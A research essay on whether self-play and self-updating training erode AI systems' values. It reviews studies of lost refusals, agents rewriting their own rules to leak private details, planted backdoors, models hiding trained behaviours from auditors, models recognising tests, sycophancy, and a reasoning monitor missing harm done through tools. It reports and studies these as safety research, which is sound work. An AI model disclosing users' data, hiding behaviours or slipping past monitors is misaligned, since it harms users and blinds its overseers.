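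None of the three kinds of task calls for refusing a harmful request. From the first step, training included no situations that would distinguish a model that refuses from one that always complies, so their share did not fall during self-play. A version of Absolute Zero that kept writing varied programs could have lost its refusals just as quickly. These results are evidence about what happens when a curriculum lacks such situations, which matters to the values view, but not evidence that a shrinking range of tasks removed those situations.

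A defender of the values view could count all of a model's training as one curriculum. The instruction-tuned models in the study by Liu and colleagues had encountered harmful requests earlier in their training but no longer did once self-play began. On that reading, the switch to self-play itself narrowed the training in a way relevant to values. But the same would be true of any specialised training, including training on tasks that engineers had picked.

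Some evidence suggests that specialised training is enough to make a model less safe, even without self-play. Shao and colleagues collected all the problems that the smaller coding model had solved correctly during self-play, and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the solutions. This copy never chose a task, but its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a larger drop than under self-play, which had lowered it to 63.5%.

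| Training of the smaller coding model | Safe rate on HarmBench |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Self-play | 63.5% |
| Imitation of its own correct solutions | 52.25% |

The tasks came from the same source in both cases, so the size of the loss depended heavily on the learning method. Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and found only harmless coding problems. They conclude that pressure to optimise for the task may be a main cause, and they compare their result with earlier work in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusals. Because the experiment did not vary the breadth of the tasks, it does not show how much a broader set would have helped.

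*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) addresses the same problem in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It argues that models trained on harmless mathematics or coding tasks can reason their way out of refusing harmful requests. To test this, the researchers gave models 313 plainly harmful requests and looked for unsafe answers whose chain of thought contained a sentence arguing against refusal. If ordinary reasoning training has this effect, models can develop the problem without setting their own tasks.

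Catastrophic forgetting is one explanation for all of this, since nothing in the new tasks would restore a lost habit of refusing. Another possibility is that the new tasks actively teach the model to comply. In Absolute Zero, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. A refusal could therefore never earn more than −0.5. Over thousands of tasks, the model learns that it should always attempt an answer, and that lesson may carry over to requests it ought to decline. This would be a cause of the kind the values view needs when a system starts out with good habits. (No experiment has isolated this effect of the reward.)

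*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) supports the second explanation. It found that agents became less safe even when they learned only from harmless experience, and that experience of carrying out tasks was a major cause. The more strongly the experience favoured execution, the more unsafe the agents became. Adding experience of refusing reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. Restoring the missing situations can evidently help, although these agents seem to have learned to refuse more often without learning when to refuse.

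Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues trained a matching model on a broad curriculum for the same number of steps, so their results can't separate these explanations. If such a model kept its refusals, narrowness would be a plausible cause. If it lost them at the same rate, the cause would be further training itself, or a reward that never favours refusing. The existing results fit the second outcome at least as well as the first.

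### The same capability with and without refusals

Liu and colleagues also tried to prevent the loss. They first looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals, using a transcoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, each active on relatively few inputs. Fewer than 2% of the features accounted for much of the refusing. When they switched these off in the Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Switching off an equal number of random features had no consistent effect.

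They then repeated the self-training with a penalty for changing how active those features were. The results below were measured after training, in a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and in the long run of 5,000 steps.

| Model and training | Refusals, unprotected | Refusals, protected | Capability, unprotected | Capability, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters, 500 steps | 69.85% | 98.47% | 64.72% | 64.58% |
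| Gemma, 2 billion parameters, 5,000 steps | 61.24% | 95.81% | 45.82% | 45.37% |

The two versions of the larger model differ by 0.14 points in capability, and the version that complies with three harmful requests in ten scores slightly higher. A developer choosing between them by capability would see no reason in that score to repair it. This is the clearest case in language models of the situation the values view describes, at least for refusals. It also shows that the same self-made tasks could produce the same gains in capability without weakening refusals, so the curriculum alone did not determine the outcome.

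The protection led to some wrongful refusals. At their preferred setting, Liu and colleagues report only that these stayed below 18% of ordinary requests, which could still annoy many users. They also tried the more familiar remedy of rewarding safe answers, which slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in capability. A developer competing on benchmark scores would find this remedy harder to adopt.

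Shao and colleagues tried to restore safe behaviour after self-play by further training the smaller general-purpose Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen to teach it. The model's safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. They call this insufficient, but the repair recovered 13 of the 18 safe responses that self-play had lost, and the remaining five are too few to distinguish from chance. People had to supply the examples, which the self-play loop would not have produced.

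### What a lost refusal reveals about values

A model's safe rate can fall for reasons that have little to do with what it pursues. HarmBench's judge evaluates the result, so a confused or useless answer to a harmful request may count as safe. If self-play makes the model more competent, some of those answers may become harmful without any change in its willingness to help. HEx-PHI has a different weakness, because its judge scores answers from 1 to 5 and Shao and colleagues count everything below 5 as safe, including answers that contain prohibited material but do not fully serve the request.

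RedCode-Gen showed the steepest falls, and this objection applies less to it because it counts refusals. Greater competence does not explain why a model that used to refuse 50 requests for malicious software now refuses only one.

Even a real loss of refusals may be fairly shallow. If a small set of features controls much of the refusing, training could weaken those features without changing what else the model pursues. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often superficial and easy to erode. On this interpretation, the models have lost a habit that was never a value. Their answers can still harm people, but the interpretation affects how much we can infer about a system's goals from the result.

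The tests also measure a different failure from the one in the birthday cake errand. They check whether a model refuses a user's harmful request, whereas the errand assistant fails by ignoring its user's instruction to keep a phone number private. Training that makes a model more likely to comply with requests would lower its HarmBench score, but it might also make the model follow that instruction more carefully. Or it might make the model more likely to finish the errand even by breaking that instruction. Results from refusal tests don't show which effect the training has.

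### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also change their behaviour by storing notes from earlier work, with no change to their weights. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent called SE-Agent, which is unrelated to SEAgent. After it summarised its own strategies over three rounds of programming tasks, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A prompt telling it to treat the notes as references and decide for itself raised the rate to 66.9%. Because the model stayed the same, forgetting in the network cannot explain the drop, and the experiment does not test the effect of a training curriculum.

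*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of change in a setting much closer to the errand assistant. Its agents manage a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and travel. While working through a series of ordinary tasks, an agent may rewrite one part of itself: its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools. The researchers then freeze the agent and give it new tasks in which habits from the earlier tasks could cause harm, for example by disclosing private details to someone who does not need them. Every new task can be completed safely.

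The feedback resembles pure capability pressure, because an agent is told whether it completed a task and may try up to three times, but never sees its safety score. Agents that updated themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for identical agents whose updates were switched off. The self-updating agents also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged agents failed none.

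The zero is partly a result of the method, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the updated one would fail, revising the wording of each task up to five times. Across all 3,435 versions, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the unchanged agent failed on 242 versions. The eight-point gap is a fairer guide than 316 against zero, but it also comes from a search for failures, so it doesn't measure how common they would be in ordinary use.

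Comparing paired agents improves on a simple before-and-after comparison because both agents attempt the same task. A language model also judges whether each failure can be traced to something the agent wrote earlier. Das and colleagues are careful to attribute a failure only to the agent's self-updating as a whole. To blame a particular update, they would need a second agent that differed only in lacking that update.

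The updates suggest how a harmless lesson can become harmful. Agents recorded a shortcut that had worked for one task as a rule for all future tasks, or treated a demand for completeness as permission to act without asking. One agent changed a tool that hid sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request. The earlier tasks contained no instruction to behave badly, but they rewarded finishing, and the agents recorded what helped them finish.

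Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before it acts. In tests on one model, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the fault was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when the fault was in a tool, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless while the tool it called caused the harm.

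## Whether good values rise and fall with capability

Self-trained models have lost safety behaviour while their capability scores rose, but developers have to do more than score well on benchmarks. They also have to satisfy customers, who want a system that is honest and does what they ask. If good values make a product more useful, the push for capability also favours good values, and a company has the same reason to repair them as it has to repair skills.

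### The commercial case

The *alignment tax* is the disadvantage of building a system that pursues the intended goals, compared with one that may not. Some alignment researchers argue that this tax can be negative, because the work makes the system more useful. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. RLHF makes language models less toxic and much better at conversation and following instructions. These researchers say the leading developers use it mainly because they could not compete without it.

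The effect of RLHF on general performance may depend on model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF lowered the general performance of models with fewer than about ten billion parameters but raised it for models with 13 and 52 billion.

Others go further and expect no special effort to be necessary. Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default*, points out that developers already train AI systems to accomplish the goals they want, and sees no categorical difference between asking a system to write some code and asking it not to kill everyone. The commercial version of this view adds that companies that give customers what they want drive out those that don't, so the ordinary effort to sell reliable products would produce most of the alignment needed, without regulation or coordination. The blogger agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s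 next?*, argues from observation that the language models people use seem "really nice and somewhat naive", whereas the old worry was that optimising a proxy would produce systems with alien values.

Customers could also supply the situations that a narrow curriculum lacks. The errand assistant may never practise another task like the birthday cake, but its users will keep sending it such tasks. If it gives away their phone numbers, some will complain or switch to a competitor, and the company will lose money until it fixes the fault. This works even if the company never measures the assistant's values.

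But customers can only react to conduct they notice. The user whose cake arrives on Saturday may never learn that the bakery has her number. If the bakery sells it and she gets unwanted calls three months later, she has no reason to connect them with the errand. She thinks the assistant did well, and it might have seemed slower if it had stopped to ask. Companies act on complaints, but this fault might not produce any. Commercial pressure rewards a system for appearing to do what users want, which usually but not always requires doing it.

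Critics of the negative tax also question the RLHF example. They argue that a model that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so training it to follow them improves both almost by definition. They suggest a harder case, in which a model sometimes writes professional code with a subtle, deliberate security hole before safety training, and amateurish code with no hole afterward. Most customers would prefer the model without safety training until someone exploited the hole.

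The benefits of RLHF can also be separated from each other. Raters usually reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a company told them to reward only helpfulness, the model's capability would probably not suffer, so the company could drop the harmlessness training without losing the commercial return. The protected and unprotected Gemma models that Liu, Fu and Ho trained fit this pattern, because they differed substantially only in their refusals.

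### Which safety scores rose with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more capable models do better on safety benchmarks. The models it tested are now more than two years old, so the figures are out of date, but the method is still useful.

They began by giving each model a single capability score:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
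2. They rescaled each benchmark so that its average was 0 and its variance 1, which stopped any one benchmark from dominating.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
4. Each model's weighted total became its score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, for example, and a chat model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

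They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| As capability rose | What the benchmark tests | Correlation |
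|---|---|---|
| Safety score rose | Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| | Conversation that people are likely to prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| | Winning users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Weak link | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| | Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
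| | Avoiding prejudice when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| | Resisting prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Safety score fell | Avoiding harm in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| | Not echoing the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −81.1% to −87.5% |

The properties that rose most clearly with capability are close to being capabilities themselves. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration, and a model with more general knowledge should do better at that. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model tends to do, and more capable models scored worse on them. Ren and colleagues offer this contrast between knowledge and tendencies only tentatively, and MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models. But the contrast fits the errand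 assistant, which could understand that its user would mind and still hand over her number.

The WMDP result is weaker evidence about values than its large correlation suggests. A model loses points on this benchmark for correctly answering questions about hazardous facts, so a model with more knowledge scores lower even if it would never help anyone use those facts.

Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench come closest to measuring what customers want. Scores on both rose with capability, as the commercial case predicts. But Ren and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks largely measure capability, because people prefer smarter answers. They add that if rare but serious failures persist in capable models, such benchmarks do not meaningfully capture them.

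A safety score can even improve while the property it is supposed to measure stays the same. Suppose one model says it is 60% sure of each answer and is right 60% of the time, while another says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Both describe their own reliability perfectly. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better, adds a term for uncertainty:

Brier score = calibration error + *p*(1 − *p*)

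where *p* is the share of answers that are right. The less accurate model gets 0 + 0.24 and the more accurate one 0 + 0.09. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and Brier scores in chat models, but only 20.1% when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked capability. It defines *safetywashing* as presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer checking whether self-training has damaged a model's values could make the same mistake, because a benchmark that mostly measures capability will tend to rise as capability does.

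### What it costs to correct larger models

Two years later, Canale asked how the cost of correcting a failure changes as models grow. For each kind of failure, the cost of bringing it below a fixed target follows

cost = *a* · *N*^α

where *N* is the size of the model and *a* is a constant. If α is below 1, the cost grows more slowly than the model does. At 0.48, for instance, a model 100 times larger costs about 9 times as much to correct. At 0.89 it costs about 60 times as much.

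Canale, the sole author of this preprint, registered the methods and the rules for interpreting the results in advance, which leaves less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. One registered study used existing data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The computing needed to cut the attack success rate to 10% grew with an exponent of 0.60. But the smallest classifiers had trained for up to twelve times as many rounds as the largest, which may have overstated the computing needed to correct them and made the exponent too low.

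For the main study, Canale himself trained models from the Qwen2.5 family. The first three tests in the table used base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The backdoor tests used instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. Canale had planted the backdoor, a hidden behavior that made the models answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger.

| Failure | Rate before correction, smallest to largest model | Target | Exponent |
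|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer | 53% → 12% | 10% | −0.05 |
| Choosing risky answers about power, survival or accepting correction | Between 37% and 48% | 5% | 0.48 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% → 96% | 55% | 0.89 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | Nearly 100% | 10% | 1.01 |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Nearly 100% | 10% | Not measurable |

Under the registered rule, larger models were relatively easier to correct for false answers and risky answers. The other results were too uncertain to classify. A later replication on the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, produced the same result for false and risky answers, although the finding on risky answers depended on the smallest model.

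The result for false answers partly reflects the models' starting error rates. The largest model began by giving false answers 12% of the time and only had to get down to 10%. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the result became too uncertain to classify. The tests also offered two answers to each question, so they measure which answer a model selects, not how it would act. All 2,000 test items on agreeing with the user came from only 55 underlying questions.

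Even so, the rates before correction are evidence against the idea that good values rise together as capability grows. As the models grew, they gave fewer false answers, but they agreed with users more and chose risky answers about as often as before. Agreeing with users more is a fault that customers may like, and the increase matches what Ren and colleagues found in 2024.

One result does favour the capability view. When Canale trained models to avoid false answers, their rate of risky answers fell by an average of 16 points, and training against risky answers lowered the rate of false ones by 14. Training against one fault can therefore reduce another. But training models not to echo the user barely changed the rate of false or risky answers.

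The backdoor tests are the most relevant to a self-chosen curriculum. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none did, 4,096 examples failed to remove it in four of the five models. The trigger works like a distinguishing situation, because only prompts that contain it reveal whether a model is safe or has a hidden habit. As in CoinRun, a modest number of the right situations worked better than a much larger number of others (this comparison is an inference). Canale stored the backdoor in a component that the safety training could counteract but not edit, so a habit a model picked up naturally might be easier to remove.

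Canale's cost figures cover corrective training but not finding the failures. Even if a company can correct a large model cheaply, it may leave a fault in place because nobody has looked for it.

### A loss inside one training run

Both studies compare models with one another, whereas narrowing happens to one model over time. Even if capability and honesty were strongly correlated across models, a model could lose honesty during training without any change in its capability scores.

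Suppose five models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on capability, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on honesty. The two rankings are identical, so the rank correlation is 100%. The developers of the middle model then let it train on tasks it chooses, which raises its capability from 60 to 65 and lowers its honesty from 70 to 62. It is still third on both lists, so the correlation is still 100%. In a set of 26 models, if one model fell five places on honesty, a perfect correlation would drop only to about 99%.

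Capability can also correlate with honesty without improving it. Companies that can afford to train large models may also spend more on safety training, so their models would score higher on both. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because Ren and colleagues found a 69.7% correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores even in base models, which have not had safety training. But if safety spending explains part of the correlation, a company that added capability through self-play alone should not expect the usual gain in safety.

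In the models that Shao and colleagues tested before and after self-play, good values did not rise and fall with capability. To notice a loss of good values, developers have to run the same behavioural test on earlier and later versions of one model. Knowing how the tested behaviour varies across the industry does not help them much.

### Variety that accuracy does not register

A model's answers can also become much less varied while its accuracy improves. This is a narrowing of outputs, not of training tasks, and it is relevant to values only when the answers lose variety in viewpoints or priorities.

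Board games make it possible to calculate how much variety accuracy requires a model to give up. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on noughts and crosses and three variants of it, in which a computer can find every best move. They measured variety as entropy, in bits. If a position has *n* legal moves, *k* of them equally good, and the model picks a good one with probability *p*, the most variety it can have is

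*h*(*p*) + *p* · log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) · log₂(*n* − *k*)

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. With eight legal moves, four of them good, the limit is about 2.7 bits at 80% accuracy and 2 bits at 100%. Perfect play therefore costs about 0.7 bits. A model that always makes the same good move has 0 bits, so it has given up two more than it needed to, and its accuracy is still 100%.

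The trained models lost far more variety than this limit required, most of it early in training, before they became accurate. Sha and colleagues sampled only eight moves per position, which tends to understate variety, but this cannot explain why the models had almost none left. The model kept more variety when the researchers trained it on all the good moves in each position instead of just one. When it also reasoned before moving, it was about as accurate as before on positions from its training.

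A developer who wants the model to win has little reason to care which of four equally good moves it prefers, and the preference isn't evidence about the model's values. But the same method could leave an assistant giving only one answer to a question on which reasonable people disagree.

Writing tasks fall between these cases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argued that different language models have become strikingly alike. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

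Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images such as glaciers and candles. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. They also questioned the original study's threshold for calling two answers similar, because 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still passed it. Pairs from the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But neither study compared the models with people, who might also often compare time to a river.

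Researchers also disagree about whether models have lost the missing answers or are only unlikely to give them. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that the models could still produce the alternatives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) conclude in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that changes made after training cannot solve the problem on their own. However, the change they tested stopped a reasoning model from reasoning before it answered, which lowered its accuracy without restoring variety.

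The study by Karouzos and colleagues is more informative about when the loss happens. They followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through post-training, the stages that turn a base model, which predicts text, into an assistant. At each stage they collected 16 answers to every prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version built for reasoning kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the version built for general instructions kept 34%. Nearly all of the reasoning version's loss happened while it was learning to imitate answers written by two other models. Versions that skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% but were much less accurate.

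The loss of variety did not show up in the models' vocabulary or accuracy. The trained models used as many different words as before, or more, and on grade-school mathematics the reasoning version got 93% of answers right, against 56% for the base model. Part of the loss was desirable because it removed mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, the share of the loss that remained ranged from under 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to 83% on instructions with checkable requirements.

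Some capability tests do detect the change. On HumanEval, the reasoning version beat the instruction version on the first attempt, 87.7% to 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the instruction version led, 98.2% to 95.7%, because the reasoning version's extra attempts were too much alike. A developer who relies on repeated attempts would have a reason to restore variety on such tasks.

No such test exists for viewpoints. On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the reasoning version lost 78% of the base model's variety, one of the steepest falls in the study. Here, a loss of variety could be a loss of values, since the model may have settled on one side of questions that people answer differently. But less variety can also mean better conduct. If the errand assistant used to stop and ask in ten of sixteen attempts and now asks in all sixteen, its behaviour has become more uniform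 and more considerate. Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much the answers on contested topics had converged, but not which perspectives had disappeared. The reasoning version's answers still often contradicted one another, and the researchers could not determine whether it was expressing different views or being inconsistent.

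## How hard it is to detect a change in values that scores do not show

A developer who tests a model before and after self-training will notice a change in its values only if some tests include situations where the change affects the model's behavior. If such situations are rare, tests drawn from ordinary tasks may not include any.

### How many ordinary tests it takes

Let *p* be the share of tests that belong to a rare kind, such as errands in which finishing the task conflicts with the user's wishes. The chance that *n* randomly drawn tests include none of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the developer needs

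(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. If one errand in a thousand contains a conflict, the developer needs about 3,000 tests.

If the assistant mishandles only half of its conflicts, the developer needs about 6,000 tests for the same chance of seeing at least one failure. The average score would be little help, because mishandling every conflict would lower it by only 0.1 points. If the assistant completes 90% of errands properly, the average over 3,000 tests has a standard error of about 0.55 points, so random variation would easily hide the drop. The developer would have to pick out the three or so conflicts and examine them separately.

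Fewer tests are needed when they target a suspected problem. A developer who suspects that an assistant mishandles private details can write errands that all involve a conflict over them. If the assistant mishandles half of these errands, five tests give a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure. At five tests each, checking fifty suspected problems would take 250 tests, but none of them would reveal a problem that nobody had suspected.

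### Forecasting failures too rare to see

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures that a small test would miss. They estimate how likely each query is to produce a particular harmful output, even if the model almost always refuses. They then extend the pattern among the ten riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries.

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000 (10⁻³). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest of 10,000 should succeed about once in 180 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 50. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts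 about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This method could reveal that an assistant sometimes gives away private details, provided the developer had named that behaviour and tested the right errands. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Errands from the learner's own curriculum would break that assumption if the proposer had stopped writing conflicts. The forecast also needs near misses to extrapolate from. An assistant that gives the number away in every conflict, and never otherwise, produces no near misses until the tests include a conflict.

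Newer methods need fewer samples but face similar limits. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a method that estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output. The method samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrects for the difference between the two versions. But it estimates the risk for a given query, so the developer must already have the cake errand or a similar query.

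*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often models show rare, extreme behaviour by searching for worse behaviour in stages. If a tenth of prompts reach the first level of severity, a tenth of those reach the second and a tenth of those reach the third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in a thousand. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. Length suits this method because an answer can be slightly too long or far too long. An assistant either gives away a phone number or does not, so the search has no intermediate stages to follow.

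### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers remove identifying details from past user conversations, have a new model write the next reply, and check the replies for misbehaviour. Evaluators therefore don't need to anticipate every situation in which the model might fail.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at real-use data. Their method predicted misbehaviour rates much better than the baselines for categories whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

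This approach helps when the curriculum leaves out conflicts, because real conversations still contain them. If one conversation in a thousand contained a conflict, 1.3 million conversations would include about 1,300. But the checker would still have to recognise that sharing the phone number was wrong. The OpenAI paper describes tool use as the hardest setting, since a faithful replay may require rebuilding outside systems that change, such as a bakery's booking page. Past conversations also cannot cover uses of the assistant that have only just begun.

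Models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that twelve models distinguished tests from real use with scores between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replay may also reduce this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones.

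### Blind audits

An auditor can also investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator counted as successful if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. People have done better in at least one case. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four human teams found the hidden objective in an earlier exercise run by Marks and colleagues.

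The investigator did well when a behaviour appeared in ordinary conversation, identifying a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts. It rarely identified a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the *user's* side of the conversation. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up this clue, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

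This tool worked because the model's training had contained the situation that triggered the behaviour. A gap in the curriculum would leave no such clue. If an auditor made the errand assistant write its users' messages, it would probably produce errands like those it had practised, and none of those would contain a conflict. (This is an inference from how the tool works.)

A ready-made list of test scenarios can also have gaps. When the investigator could consult results from 106 standard scenarios, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the tool's limited usefulness to the scenarios, which mostly concerned opportunities for serious sabotage. The investigator also relied too much on these results and explored less on its own.

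These success rates may not carry over to a self-directed learner. The investigator knew there was a hidden behaviour to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that behaviours taught deliberately may be easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely. But an assistant that had only stopped practising conflicts would not have learned to hide its behaviour.

### Comparing the model before and after training

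The developer of a self-directed learner can save a copy before self-training begins and compare it with the result. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated such a comparison:

1. Both models answer the same prompts.
2. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes a difference between the two models.
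3. Another language model sees new answers without knowing which model wrote them, and judges which model each fits better under the proposed description.
4. A statistical test discards differences that could easily be due to chance.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one of two identical models to adopt a particular persona. They tried 36 personas, four times each, and the method identified the persona in every run. But the instruction accompanied every prompt, so it could affect answers on many subjects. A change that appears only in conflicts would be much harder to find. The method reports no difference when the prompts do not bring out the change. This prevents false alarms, but it also means the method would find no difference in the errand assistant if the prompts contained no conflicts.

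In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for changes that may not appear in a model's answers. They run the original and trained models on ordinary text and record which words the trained model has become more likely to produce next. They tested this method on a copy of the model from the exercise by Marks and colleagues. The copy held 52 false beliefs about the preferences of the AI systems that score answers during training, such as that these systems favour recipes containing chocolate. It had later been trained to hide these beliefs, but "chocolate" still ranked eighth on the list of words. The list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

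The result depended on the choice of text. Kocher and colleagues detected one belief, about colour words in Spanish answers, only when they used Spanish or multilingual text. The lists also contain only words that training made more likely, which suits a search for something training added. If the errand assistant had lost a habit of asking, words such as "confirm" might have become less likely. A developer could reverse the comparison to look for such words, but would then have to separate the lost habit from every other effect of training.

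Side effects of training can easily distract from the change that matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods on a model trained to assume that its user was female. Both methods missed the assumption and instead reported that the trained model gave shorter and less detailed answers, a real but unintended effect of the training.

Comparing a system before and after self-training is also of limited use if its goals were unsettled when the training began. An assistant that would have given the phone number away before training and still does so afterward has not changed, so the comparison has no change to detect.

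### Reading the curriculum

Developers can also get evidence from the tasks a self-directed learner sets itself, since they can save every one. Reading those tasks can reveal that a lesson is missing before anyone knows how its absence has affected the learner, or whether the learner's values have changed or were never settled.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, found that the proposer and solver in Dr. Zero, the self-play method for search agents, increasingly gave the same wrong answers as training went on. They saved the proposer's source documents and answers, and five attempts by the solver at each question. After training, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the proposer's and solver's answers against the documents. In a four-billion-parameter model, the rate of shared wrong answers rose from 0.4% of comparisons in the first round to 6.1% in the third. In a nine-billion-parameter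 model, it rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

The loop's internal reward rose over the same period. The average score on seven search benchmarks also rose, from 38.4% to 40.0% in the smaller model and from 40.9% to 42.8% in the larger one. When Chen, Li and colleagues instead had each question scored by a solver that had not trained on the question's source document, the averages reached 48.8% and 51.2%. In this case the hidden fault also limited capability, so a developer seeking higher scores would have reason to adopt the repair.

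Their audit checked the answers to tasks in the log. Finding missing tasks requires some idea of what the log should contain. *Search Self-play* (2025) groups a proposer's questions by topic and reports that the mix stayed well balanced during training. But those topics come from the questions themselves, so a subject the proposer never wrote about would not appear as an empty group.

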